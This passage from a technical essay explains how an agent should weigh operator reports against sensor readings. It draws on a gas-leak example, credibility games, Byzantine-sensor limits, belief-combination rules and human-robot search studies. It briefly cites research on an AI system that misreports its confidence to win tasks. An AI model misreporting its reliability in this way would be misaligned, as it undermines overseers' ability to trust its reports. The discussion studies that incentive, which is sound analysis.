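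This result depends heavily on what each sensor assumes about the others. If each assumes that the others will copy its rule, the error with ten sensors is only 0.08. Taking reports one at a time also helps. If each sensor's objective depends only on the estimate right after its own message, a second sensor lowers the error from 0.28 to 0.10. An agent with several operators who have a stake in its decision may therefore do better to question them in turn and update after each answer than to average all their reports at the end.

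The model's main weakness is its assumption that the operator commits to a reporting rule beforehand. An operator can't bind themselves this way, and decides what to say after seeing the room. The model also requires the agent to know how strong operators' wishes about the decision usually are. It gives a good reason to keep listening to an operator who has a stake in the decision, but the agent can't copy the model's weights for reports.

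### Building credibility and spending it

An operator with a perfect record may be honest, or may not yet have had a reason to lie. Suppose an operator has made 20 correct reports on quiet rounds. Beta counting from α = β = 2 would raise their expected accuracy from 0.50 to 0.92. But honest and interested operators both report "no leak" on quiet rounds, so the record is no evidence of motive. If half of all operators are interested, there is still a 50% chance that this one is.

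*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who has to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party benefits from building a reputation for accuracy and, in some situations, from later exploiting it to deceive. Suppose an operator loses 1 from a short stoppage and 10 from a long one. If admitting a leak causes a short stoppage now but would make the agent believe a false "no leak" later, when a long stoppage is at stake, the operator benefits from admitting it whenever the chance of that later occasion is above 10%.

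An operator can therefore make even a report against interest to gain trust that will be useful later. If half of the operators are interested, a single admission lowers the probability that this operator is interested to 13% or less only if interested operators make such admissions at most 15% as often as honest ones. If all interested operators admitted small leaks to gain trust, an admission would not be evidence of honesty. The agent should give more weight to an operator's record from occasions when lying would have brought a large benefit, and should be careful when the stakes are suddenly much higher than before.

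Concern for reputation can also lead an honest operator to misreport. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one option. Recommending that option lowers the adviser's reputation even if the advice proves correct. An adviser who wants to be listened to in future may therefore recommend the other option against their own judgement. If this concern is strong enough, the advice carries no information. In the compressor room, an honest operator who fears being taken for a company loyalist could say "leak" after seeing nothing, so the agent would be wrong to give every report of "leak" full weight. Morris also found that concern for reputation restrains biased advisers and helps to reveal them, and these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm.

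Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analysed the reverse situation, in which an AI system reports how confident it is and a person decides whether to give it the task. The system may be honest, or it may want as much work as possible. They proved that honest reporting by every system is not an equilibrium of their two-period game. If the person believed that all reports were honest, they would blame any failure on bad luck, so a false report would be safe for the system. An agent that fully trusts its operators makes false reports safe for them in the same way, because it treats every missed leak as an honest mistake.

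In that game, the person sees how well the system performs only if they give it the task, so the system can hide a likely failure by persuading them not to. The plant's records are similarly incomplete whenever nobody inspects the compressor.

### How many hostile sources it takes

A hostile source wants the receiver to be wrong, whatever the decision. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) asked how many hostile sensors it takes to make all the reports useless to a fusion centre, the computer that combines them. ("Byzantine" is the field's term for sources that may falsify data.) In their model, each sensor sends a single yes or no, and all the sensors are equally accurate, with conditionally independent errors. Each hostile sensor acts on its own observation, and the centre doesn't know which sensors are hostile.

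Let α be the share of hostile sources. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a hostile source turns an observed "leak" into "no leak", and *f*₀ the probability that it does the reverse. Hostile sources shrink the gap between the rates of "leak" reports with and without a leak:

gap = honest gap × (1 − α(*f*₀ + *f*₁))

The gap disappears when α(*f*₀ + *f*₁) = 1. If hostile sources reverse everything they see, *f*₀ and *f*₁ are both 1, so the gap disappears when half of the sources are hostile. If more than half are hostile, they have to reverse only some of what they see to keep the gap at zero, because the centre could otherwise learn to reverse their reports.

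Operators who always say "no leak" falsify in only one direction, so *f*₁ = 1 and *f*₀ = 0. The gap then disappears only if every operator does this. If half do, it shrinks from 0.70 to 0.35, so the reports are still quite informative. But once the share of such operators passes 13%, a single "no leak" after an alarm can no longer change the agent's decision. The 50% limit is useful to the designer of a large sensor network because it marks the point where the data become worthless, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide when to believe one operator.

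The limit also changes with the type of data and the defence. Where sensors send measurements, attackers can choose how far to falsify them, and *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) shows that fewer than half can then be enough. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a defence that can work even against a hostile majority. The centre isolates any source whose reports deviate from the statistics it expects of honest sources. This requires statistics on honest reports, which the agent does not have for a new operator.

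### Making the truth worth telling

The plant could pay operators for reports that prove correct. After an alarm, an operator who has seen signs of a leak thinks the probability of a leak is 0.89. The operator would therefore have a 0.89 probability of earning the reward by telling the truth and a 0.11 probability by lying. To make telling the truth worthwhile, the reward has to be at least 1.3 times what the operator gains by avoiding the stoppage.

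Such a reward can backfire when the detector is silent. Leaks are rare and the detector catches most of them, so signs of a leak raise the probability only to 0.09. An operator who is paid for being right would say "no leak" despite seeing those signs, because that answer is correct 91% of the time. A proper scoring rule avoids this by asking for a probability and paying the most, on average, for an honest one. For example, the payment could fall with the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a leak and 0 for no leak. But Arghal and colleagues point to research showing that such guarantees can fail if the outcome depends on the decision or the forecaster has a stake in it, as an operator may well have.

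Paying for accuracy also requires someone to find out what happened. Peer prediction avoids this by paying according to how a report compares with other people's. In the simplest version, the operator earns a reward if their report matches that of a colleague who inspects the room separately. If the colleague is honest, an operator who has seen signs of a leak after an alarm will match them 72% of the time by telling the truth and 28% by lying. The reward then has to be at least 2.25 times the operator's gain from avoiding the stoppage. If more than 31% of colleagues always say "no leak", even an operator with no stake earns more by saying the same, so this kind of payment fails when interested operators are common.

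Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, designed more careful payments that reward both effort and honesty even when no one knows the true value. They show that sources make no effort and report anything if paid a flat fee, and exaggerate their accuracy if the fee rises with the accuracy they claim. But the model assumes that sources care only about their pay and the cost of their effort, so it doesn't cover an operator who also cares whether the plant stops.

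With several sources, the agent can reduce the gain from lying without paying anyone. Suppose ten people report the position of a leak that is 100 m along a pipe, and one of them wants the estimate to be 105 m. If the others report truthfully, that person can move the average to 105 m by reporting 150 m, but the median stays at 100 m. Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni (2015), in *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms*, proved that truth-telling is an equilibrium under the median if everyone knows the exact value and no coalition has a majority. The equilibrium is weak because one person's report doesn't change the result, whether it is true or false. When observations are noisy, people gain by shifting their reports from what they saw in the direction they want. The median of two reports is their average, so this method can't help an agent that has only one operator and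 one detector.

Random audits work with a single operator. Suppose the plant inspects 10% of alarms, chosen at random, and penalises wrong reports. The penalty has to apply to both errors, because if only a false "no leak" were penalised, honest operators could avoid the penalty by always saying "leak". To deter an operator from hiding signs of a leak, the penalty has to be about 13 times their gain from avoiding the stoppage. That would be harsh on honest operators, whose "no leak" after an alarm is wrong 18% of the time. Auditing half of all alarms would lower the necessary penalty to 2.6 times the gain, but would require many more inspections. Each inspection also gives the agent an independent check on that alarm.

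A plant can reduce all these rewards and penalties by paying the shift the same bonus whether or not the compressor stops, and by promising not to hold an honest false alarm against anyone. Flat pay gives the operator no reason to look carefully, so the plant should add a modest reward for accuracy. No pay scheme can remove every personal stake in the decision, though, because an operator may still want to get home on time or avoid restarting the compressor in the middle of the night.

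## When the operator and the sensors contradict each other

When an operator with no reason to lie contradicts a detector, the agent has to decide whether the contradiction makes the operator's report less credible. In the gas leak example it does, because "no leak" reports are wrong far more often when they contradict an alarm, but the error rates already account for this. The contradiction also makes the alarm less credible, raising the chance that it is false from 50% to 82%. An agent that then lowers its trust in the operator again for disagreeing counts the same evidence twice.

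Many fusion methods lower a source's weight when it disagrees with the others, or replace Dempster's rule when sources disagree strongly. Much of the argument for these methods starts from one example.

### Zadeh's two doctors

In Lotfi Zadeh's example, a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis, another assigns 0.99 to concussion, and each assigns the remaining 0.01 to a tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, which gets a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the tumour's mass up to 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely becomes certain.

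The problem arises because the first doctor assigns zero to concussion and the second assigns zero to meningitis, so each rules out the other's diagnosis. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if we start from equal priors and multiply the doctors' probabilities.

Suppose instead that each doctor has a reliability of 0.9. Discounting turns the first opinion into 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 uncommitted, and does the same to the second with concussion. Before scaling, Dempster's rule now gives:

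tumour: 0.009² + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019

meningitis: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891

concussion: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891

uncommitted: 0.1² = 0.01

Dividing by the total of 0.1901 gives a belief of about 0.01 in the tumour and 0.47 each in meningitis and concussion. Even a one-in-10,000 chance that each doctor is unreliable would cut belief in the tumour from 1 to 0.34.

People still disagree about what the example proves. Daniel argues in *Several Notes on Belief Combination* that the original answer must be right if both doctors are reliable and independent, because the tumour is the only diagnosis that neither has ruled out. If the doctors are only partly reliable, or if someone recorded their opinions as more certain than they were, Daniel blames the inputs rather than the rule.

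In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with electronics. They represented each doctor by a circuit that sent current through three lamps in proportion to that doctor's beliefs, using 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.99 and 0.01. With both circuits connected, the lamps for the two main diagnoses each took about 45% of the current and the tumour lamp took 10%, which matches a simple average. But currents from connected circuits add up, so the design had averaging built in. The result gives no reason to think that two doctors' opinions about the same patient should be averaged.

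A stronger criticism concerns the conflict check that defenders of Dempster's rule often advise before trusting its result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no theory establishes how much conflict is too much. With a limit of 0.70, an agent would accept a result at 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001. In the gas leak case, the conflict is 0.69, and raising the operator's reliability from 0.78 to 0.79 would push it past 0.70, although the situation would hardly have changed.

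I think Daniel is right about the mathematics, but his defence is little help to an agent, which can rarely be certain that its sources are reliable. The agent should therefore include some doubt about every source before combining the reports, and should never let a detector or an operator assign exactly zero to a possibility.

### Where other rules put the conflict

Several rules keep the multiplication in Dempster's rule but treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule moves all the conflicting mass to Θ, the set of all possibilities. Dubois and Prade's rule moves each conflicting product to the possibilities in dispute, so the clash between meningitis and concussion becomes belief in "meningitis or concussion". Murphy's rule averages the sources' masses, then uses Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself n − 1 times for n sources. Averaging leaves less conflict to remove.

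The table applies them to the doctors and to the gas leak. The last column adds the 10% prior, using the plausibilities as likelihoods.

| Rule | The two doctors | Alarm and "no leak": leak / no leak / uncommitted | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Tumour 1 | 0.64 / 0.28 / 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Yager | Tumour 0.0001, uncommitted 0.9999 | 0.20 / 0.09 / 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Dubois and Prade | "Meningitis or concussion" 0.98, tumour 0.0001, the rest on the other two pairs | 0.20 / 0.09 / 0.72 | 0.11 |
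| Murphy | Meningitis 0.50, concussion 0.50, tumour 0.0002 | 0.53 / 0.43 / 0.04 | 0.12 |

On a yes-or-no question, Dubois and Prade's rule is the same as Yager's, because "leak or no leak" includes every possibility and so equals Θ. Both rules make the agent less careful about gas here, even though they look cautious. Moving the conflict to Θ discards most of the alarm along with most of the operator's report, so the probability moves back toward the prior. If leaks were present 20% of the time, Bayes' rule would give a leak probability of 0.33 and the agent should stop the plant, but under Yager's rule the probability would be 0.22 and the agent would keep the plant running.

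These rules are also generally not associative, as Denœux (2007) points out in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, so the result can depend on which reports the agent combines first. This is a practical drawback for software that handles events in whatever order they arrive.

Smets left the conflicting mass on the empty set. According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), this treats the list of possibilities as open, so the truth may be something not on it. In the compressor room, a cleaning solvent could set off the detector while the operator correctly reports that no gas is leaking. The agent can then add "solvent" to its list, which is more useful than redistributing the mass among the original possibilities.

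Pichon, Destercke and Burger, in *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, also look for the cause of a conflict in the assumptions about the sources. They relax those assumptions until the reports no longer contradict each other, while trying to keep the answer as precise as possible. Suppose the detectors place a leak in pipe section 3 and the operator places it in section 4. They can't both be exactly right, but if each may be off by one section, the detectors allow sections 2 to 4 and the operator allows 3 to 5, so the leak is in section 3 or 4. The approach helps much less when one reports a leak and the other reports no leak, because trusting only the detectors and trusting only the operator both remove the contradiction and give equally precise answers.

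### When the odd one out is right

Conflict-based discounting lowers the reliability of sources that disagree with the rest. Zhou, Martin and Pan (2017), in *Evidence combination for a large number of sources*, give one formula for it:

reliability = (1 − conflict^λ)^(1/λ)

Here "conflict" measures how far a source disagrees with the others, and λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With λ = 1, the reliability is 1 minus the conflict. Zhou and colleagues' own method is even simpler. It groups sources that support the same answer, combines the sources in each group, and discounts each result based on the group's share of all the sources.

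In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a single source gives 0.9 to one answer and five weak sources each give between 0.1 and 0.3 to another. Under Dempster's rule, the five combine to only 0.64, and the single source's answer wins by 0.77 to 0.15. Under their method, the group of five keeps five-sixths of its weight and the single source keeps one-sixth, so the answer from the five weak sources wins by 0.45 to 0.07.

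That makes sense for a crowd of online workers, where Zhou and colleagues can plausibly assume that most are reliable, but it works poorly for an eyewitness. In the earlier example, only the operator can see and report the leak behind the partition. If conflict is the share of other sources that disagree, the operator's conflict is 1 and their reliability drops to 0, so the agent discards the only report of the leak. Each of the two instruments disagrees only with the operator, so it keeps a reliability of 0.5.

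The agent can avoid this by accounting for coverage. The instruments can't detect gas behind the partition, so the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1. The operator's report then raises the probability of a leak from the prior of 0.10 to 0.47, whereas the earlier calculation gave 0.03. The agent should therefore stop the plant.

With one operator and one detector, conflict-based discounting runs into the identifiability problem again. Each source disagrees with the other equally, so the disagreement can't show which one is wrong. If the agent lowers both reliabilities by the same proportion, it has weaker evidence and no better idea of which source to doubt.

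A majority of sensors can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which a stray signal makes two sensors of the same type malfunction, and the pair outvotes a working sensor of another type. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the matching sensors first and then weighing the result against the third, so that the pair counts as one source.

### Two alarms, one fault

How much a second detector adds depends on why it agrees with the first. Suppose it also alarms, and the operator again says "no leak". If the two detectors' errors are conditionally independent, the agent multiplies in a second ratio of 9:

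odds of a leak = 1/9 × 9 × 9 × 2/9 = 2

This is a probability of 0.67, so the agent should stop the plant. But if the detectors share a fault and always alarm together, the second alarm adds no information, so the probability stays at 0.18 and the agent should keep the plant running.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the detectors miss leaks independently but some of their false alarms coincide. The second alarm then justifies stopping the plant if the second detector also gives a false alarm in fewer than 60% of the cases where the first one does. A maintenance log might well contain the actual percentage.

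Daniel goes further and counts several sensors that measure the same property as a single argument repeated, even if each takes its own measurement. I think this is too strict, because a second detector helps rule out a fault that only the first could have. Daniel's example of two experts observing an aircraft is more useful. If both are on the same hotel terrace, they share a viewpoint and a method. Their agreement is worth more if one of them is instead at a distant radar screen, because they then share neither.

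The agent can't tell from agreement alone whether reports are dependent. Daniel imagines a weather forecast, a postcard and a newspaper photograph that all indicate sunshine in Brest on 1 April 1910. Whether these sources are independent depends on how each came about, and they would be no more independent if they disagreed.

Shafer shows how to handle a known shared cause of error, such as the dog that Betty and Sally might both mistake for a burglar. Dempster's rule can combine their reports if we treat the dog's presence as a separate question, with its own evidence, alongside the evidence for each woman's reliability.

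For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a dog was in the house, in which case neither report is evidence of a burglar. Otherwise, each witness is independently reliable with probability 0.9. The belief in a burglar is then 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79. An agent that accounted for the dog by lowering each witness's reliability to 0.72, then combined the reports as independent, would get 0.92. More witnesses to the same noise could not raise the correct belief above 0.80 without evidence about the dog.

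Steam could have the same effect in the compressor room as the dog. Suppose steam is present 8% of the time, whether or not there is a leak, and always sets off both detectors but doesn't affect the operator. Each detector still alarms in 90% of leaks and 10% of other cases, counting the times when steam is present, and the detectors' other errors are independent. After two alarms and a "no leak" report from the operator, the probability of a leak is then 0.20 instead of 0.67. A humidity sensor would be very useful here, because the probability would drop to 0.02 if it showed steam and rise to 0.98 if it showed dry air.

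### Evidence shared to an unknown extent

Often the agent suspects that its sources overlap but can't say how. The operator may have glanced at the detector's display, or two operators may have talked on the way out. Denœux's cautious rule is meant for reliable sources whose overlap is unknown. When two reports support the same claim, Dempster's rule multiplies the masses they leave uncommitted, while the cautious rule keeps the smaller of the two. If two alarms each leave 1/9 uncommitted, together they leave 1/81 under Dempster's rule but still 1/9 under the cautious rule. The second alarm changes nothing under the cautious rule, so adding the operator's report and the prior gives 0.18 again.

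For more complicated reports, the rule breaks each mass function into simple pieces, one for each set of possibilities, and keeps the stronger piece for each set. The order in which reports are combined doesn't matter, and combining an ordinary report like these with itself leaves it unchanged. If two experts share some evidence, the rule counts that part only once. But it also ignores new support, so two detectors with quite separate faults would count no more than one.

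The cautious rule doesn't settle contradictions either. "Leak" and "no leak" support different claims, so for these two reports it gives the same result as Dempster's rule. It may be most useful as one end of a range, with full independence giving 0.67 and complete overlap giving 0.18. If both values led to the same action, the agent could ignore overlap. Here they lead to different actions, so the agent needs to find out how much overlap there is.

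Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, deals with the same problem for measurements. Let *a* and *b* be two estimates with error variances *A* and *B*. For a weight ω (omega) between 0 and 1, the combined estimate *c* has a variance *C*:

1/*C* = ω/*A* + (1 − ω)/*B*

*c* = *C* × (ω*a*/*A* + (1 − ω)*b*/*B*)

The agent chooses the ω that makes *C* smallest. The usual formula for independent errors gives both terms a weight of 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so the method never overstates the precision of the result, however strongly the errors are correlated, as long as neither source understates its own variance.

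In the earlier leak example, the sensor put the leak at 100 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m, and the operator put it at 130 m, with a standard deviation of 5 m. Treating the errors as independent gave 124 m with a standard deviation of 4.5 m. Covariance intersection gives 130 m and 5 m, because with a single quantity it picks the more precise source. It can combine the sources when each is more precise in a different direction. If the operator's standard deviation is 5 m east–west and 10 m north–south, and the sensor's is 10 m east–west and 5 m north–south, covariance intersection with equal weights gives 6.3 m in both directions, compared with 4.5 m if the errors are assumed independent.

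Neither calculation accounts for why the two estimates are 30 m apart. If the operator counted from the wrong pipe support, their true error is much larger than 5 m and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Whether surprise should lower trust

Philosophers disagree about a related case, in which a source contradicts what the listener already believes. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model in which a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. Let *r* be the listener's trust, meaning the probability that the source is reliable. Let *h* be the probability of the reported event before the report, and *a* the chance that an unreliable source would report it. Then:

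new trust = *h* × *r* / (*h* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*)

Suppose the agent's trust in an operator is 0.80, *a* is 0.5, and the probability of a leak is 0.10. If the operator then reports a leak, the agent's trust falls to 0.44, but the probability of a leak rises to 0.50. A surprising report can therefore lower the agent's trust in its source and still be strong evidence for what it says.

The case for revising trust this way is that it follows from Bayes' rule and that further evidence can reverse the loss. If a second, independent operator with the same trust also reports a leak, the probability of a leak rises to 0.90 and trust in the first operator returns to exactly 0.80. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes how several independent witnesses may justify more confidence in an implausible story than in a plausible one, because they are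 unlikely to have separately invented the same odd story.

Not every improbable report should lower trust, though. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, considers a witness who announces the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Each number had only a 1% chance of winning, but the witness had to name one, and no number was more suspicious than another. A prior probability of 0.75 that the witness is telling the truth therefore stays at 0.75. If a second, equally reliable witness then names a different ticket, the probability that each is right falls to 0.43. Likewise, an operator who reports that valve 37 out of 100 similar valves is leaking shouldn't lose trust for being specific, but may lose some if that kind of leak hardly ever happens.

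McGrew also criticises Bovens and Hartmann's model because real witnesses are imperfect but don't report at random. An operator who misses some leaks still bases their report on what they observe in the room.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, tested whether revising trust in a source according to how surprising its reports are makes beliefs more accurate. Besides Bovens and Hartmann's model, they used one by Erik Olsson, in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. Simulated listeners started with a trust of about two-thirds and no idea whether the claim was true. They received ten reports from one source and updated their belief and their trust after each. On average, their final beliefs were hardly more accurate than those of listeners whose trust never changed. Under both models, listeners failed to recognise a source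 that always said the opposite of the truth, because its reports agreed with each other and the listeners had begun by trusting it.

Giving the listeners the true base rate of the claim improved their estimates of the source's trustworthiness much more than it improved their beliefs about the claim. When the base rate was extreme and the source was good, listeners using Olsson's model did worse than those who kept their trust fixed, because their expectations were so strong that they almost ignored the reports. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) similarly concludes that adjusting trust in this way can help if background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically in unfavourable conditions.

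As Merdes and colleagues note, the problem arises partly because the listeners stored belief and trust separately. The earlier example of the careful operator and the guesser had the same flaw. Here, that flaw can make an agent ignore a correct warning.

Suppose the detector and the camera have both failed without anyone noticing, so the agent puts the probability of a leak at only 0.03. The operator inspects the room three times and correctly reports a leak each time. The table applies Olsson's model to this case, first treating belief and trust as separate numbers and then tracking them jointly.

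| "Leak" reports so far | Trust, stored separately | Leak, stored separately | Leak, calculated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.062 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.045 | 0.110 |

If the agent updates trust and the probability of a leak separately, trust falls below 0.5 after the second report. The agent then treats the operator as more often wrong than right, so the third warning lowers its estimate that there is a leak. Updating the two jointly avoids this reversal, but the resulting leak probability of 0.11 is still far below the 0.25 at which the agent should stop the plant. The prior still reflects the instruments' false negative readings, and no method of updating trust in the operator can correct that.

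Errors become entrenched this way because the agent uses a mistaken belief to discredit the source that could correct it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a more general result about polarisation. In its model, limited trust alone can make people favour news that fits their beliefs. But the same mixed evidence can strengthen opposite beliefs only if the way people treat untrusted evidence depends on what they already believed. Revising trust in a source according to how surprising its reports are creates this dependence.

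When a report is surprising, an agent should therefore adjust its trust in the operator within its calculation about that event, where later evidence can still reverse the change. It shouldn't permanently record a mistake against the operator until somebody has checked the room. Otherwise, two agents with different priors could hear the same honest report, and one could record it as a mistake while the other recorded it as correct.

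### Telling a faulty detector from a mistaken operator

To find out whether the operator or the sensor is wrong, the agent needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Another reading from the same detector rarely helps, because a stuck sensor and a real leak would both produce a second alarm.

Exposing the detector to clean air is a better test. Suppose the detector is stuck in alarm 8% of the time, whether or not there is a leak, and this causes most of its false alarms. If it keeps alarming in clean air, its alarm is not evidence about the room, and the operator's report of "no leak" brings the probability of a leak to 0.02. If the alarm clears in clean air and returns in the room, the detector isn't stuck. The probability of a leak then rises from 0.18 to 0.50, and the agent should stop the plant despite the operator's report.

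An agent can ask the operator how they checked, including where they stood, whether they used a hand-held meter, and whether they had seen the alarm before reporting. The answers can reverse the agent's decision, as they did for the operator who only glanced in from the door. A second person helps most if they enter without hearing the first report and use a different method. Two people who listen for a hiss over the same compressor noise may both miss it.

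Past disagreements can also help, once someone has checked who was right. A detector that contradicts every operator on both dry and wet days probably needs recalibrating. If it contradicts them only when the room is full of steam, the steam is the more likely cause, and a new detector of the same type would raise the same false alarms. An operator who misses leaks that several kinds of instrument detect may need training or a better place to stand.

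## Tests of human reports fused with sensor data

Most experiments that fuse people's reports with sensor data are searches. A robot with a short-range camera looks for a hidden object, while a person who can see other parts of the area sends it messages. The researchers compare the robot's results with and without the messages. The messages usually help, but a robot that trusts them too much can do worse than one that ignores them.

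### From a phrase to a probability

To use a message such as "it's near the wall", the robot needs to know how probable those words are for each place the object could be. Ahmed, Sample and Campbell (2013), in *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human–Robot Collaboration*, modelled this with the softmax function. Each phrase gets a score that depends on the object's position, and the function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

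P(phrase | position) = exp(score of the phrase) / sum of exp(score) over all the phrases

Suppose a person always chooses between "next to", "near" and "far from", and that the scores for these phrases at a distance of *d* metres are 0, *d* − 1 and 2*d* − 5. The probability of "near" is then 0.67 if the object is 3 m away and 0.12 if it is 6 m away, so hearing "near" favours 3 m over 6 m by a likelihood ratio of about 5.6. These probabilities form a confusion matrix with a row for each phrase and a column for each possible position.

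In *Categorical Soft Data Fusion via Variational Bayesian Importance Sampling* (2011), Ahmed, Sample and colleagues tried the method with one person and one real robot. The robot searched an indoor course for five traffic cones hidden behind walls. The person sat at a computer, saw a small part of the course directly and the rest only through the robot's camera, and built messages from menus. In two of the three missions the team found all five cones in under 15 minutes. In the third it found four in 15 minutes and the last after 21. The best search without messages found two cones in 15 minutes and three after 20. The difference is large, but one person and three missions can't show how much it would vary between people.

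The person sent an average of 61 messages per mission, often repeating a claim to "convince" the robot. The software didn't match messages to specific cones, so it gave each message little weight. In a simple version of this approach, when five cones are still hidden, the map updated by the message gets a weight of one fifth and the old map gets four fifths. If a cone has a 5% chance of being behind a certain wall and the message has a likelihood ratio of 20, Bayes' rule alone would raise the chance to 51%. The weighted version raises it to only 14%, and the person has to send the message four times to reach about 50%.

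The robot gives each message too little weight but counts every repetition as new evidence, so the two errors partly cancel. An operator who learned to repeat a claim until the agent acted could get it to act on a false claim in the same way.

Muesing avoids the second error by making the probability of each report depend on the same person's previous report. Suppose an operator who has missed a leak has a 90% chance of missing it again on a second look, and one who has correctly reported "no leak" repeats this 98% of the time. The second "no leak" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.98, so it lowers the probability of a leak only from 0.18 to 0.17. If the reports were independent, the probability would fall to 0.05. Muesing tested the method on simulated operators ranging from "novice" to "expert". The method improved the automated system's classification of targets while it was still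 learning how often each operator erred.

### A drone, a moving target and 36 people

Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested a larger system, HARPS (Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing), with both simulated and real people. It steers a simulated drone that chases a moving target across a square kilometre. A person watches feeds from cameras around the area, sketches landmarks on a map, and sends messages such as "the target is inside the mountains". The drone can also ask questions, such as whether the target is north of the farm.

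With simulated people who answered correctly 90% of the time, the drone caught the target within ten minutes in 82% of 250 runs, compared with 63% without help. Burks and colleagues then varied the person's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed, each from 30% to 95%, with 50 runs for each combination. People who were right half the time gave no significant help, as expected of random answers. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect, although drones that underestimated the person did slightly better on average than drones that overestimated them.

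No combination did significantly worse than the drone alone, but with only 50 runs, a capture rate could be about 12 percentage points below the drone's without the difference being significant.

The 36 real participants each helped with three searches of up to 15 minutes. The drone caught the target in 77.8% of searches when participants could only answer its questions, 88.9% when they could only volunteer information, and 97.2% when they could do both. Without a person, it succeeded in 47.5% of 40 runs (or 45.5%, according to a table in the same paper). The participants' reports clearly helped, but participants could see through seven cameras that the drone couldn't use, so other ways of passing on what they saw might have helped just as much. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the error model.

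Captures tended to be faster for participants who reported more accurately, but accuracy accounted for only 11% of the variation in capture time. One participant's first message put the target in the wrong area, but it brought the drone close enough to locate the target by asking follow-up questions.

Another participant knowingly gave a false report because the drone kept returning to a town with many roads and the participant wanted it to look elsewhere. The participant shared the drone's goal but disagreed with its route. Burks and colleagues point out that saying the target was not in the town would have worked equally well. An agent could reduce the temptation to lie by letting operators object to its plan separately from reporting what they see.

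### Judging each statement against the map

HARPS assumes an overall accuracy for the person. Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, instead estimate the probability that each individual statement is correct. Their method compares the statement with what the robot already believes, then keeps both possibilities open:

new map = P(statement is false) × old map + P(statement is true) × updated map

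Suppose that 10% of statements are false, and that a false statement is equally likely to name any of ten areas. If the map gives the named area a probability of 0.02, the chance that the statement is false is:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.36

If the map gives the area 0.30, the chance is only 0.04. In the first case, the statement raises the area's probability from 0.02 to 0.65. If the robot goes there and finds nothing, it still has the rest of its old map. A robot that fully trusted the statement would have set every other area to zero.

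Wakayama and Ahmed tested the method in a simulated search on Mars. A rover had to find four rock specimens in a 50-metre square, with help from a simulated astronaut who also had pictures from a drone. The astronaut's positive statements, such as "some good calcite is in front of you", were false 10% of the time when based on the rover's camera and 20% of the time when based on the drone's. The rover could handle the statements in five ways:

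| How the rover treats the statements | Searches that found all four, out of 20 | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 2.4 |
| Trusts every one | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gives each interpretation a fixed weight | 14 | 3.4 |
| Keeps only the most probable interpretation | 5 | 2.15 |
| Weighs every interpretation by its probability | 19 | 3.95 |

Full trust did worse than ignoring the astronaut, even though most statements were true, because one false statement could remove the correct location from the map. The advantage of calculated weights over fixed ones is less certain because, with only 20 runs each, a gap at least as large as 19 to 14 would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

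The method didn't reliably identify false statements. In one run, it gave one false statement a 41% chance of being false and another only 12%, barely above the initial 10%. The second statement was consistent with the rover's existing estimate. The method still succeeded because it never treated any statement as certain, so later observations could correct a mistake.

Wakayama and Ahmed also tested the rover with the wrong rate for how often the human's statements were false. It completed fewer searches when its assumed rate was too low. It did better when the assumed rate was correct or too high, except when half of the statements were false and the assumed rate was correct. They recommend erring on the side of caution.

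The gas leak example also supports caution about the operator's reports. Over 1,000 occasions, an agent that relies on the detector alone has a loss of 220, from 180 stoppages at 1 each and ten missed leaks at 4 each. If it also uses the operator's reports and correctly assumes that the operator misses 20% of leaks, the loss falls to 193. If the operator really misses 50% but the agent still assumes 20%, the loss rises to 274, which is worse than ignoring the operator. If the operator misses 20% but the agent assumes 50%, it stops the plant after every alarm and loses 220, the same as with the detector alone. With these figures, trusting the operator too much adds 54 to the loss, twice the 27 added by trusting them too little.

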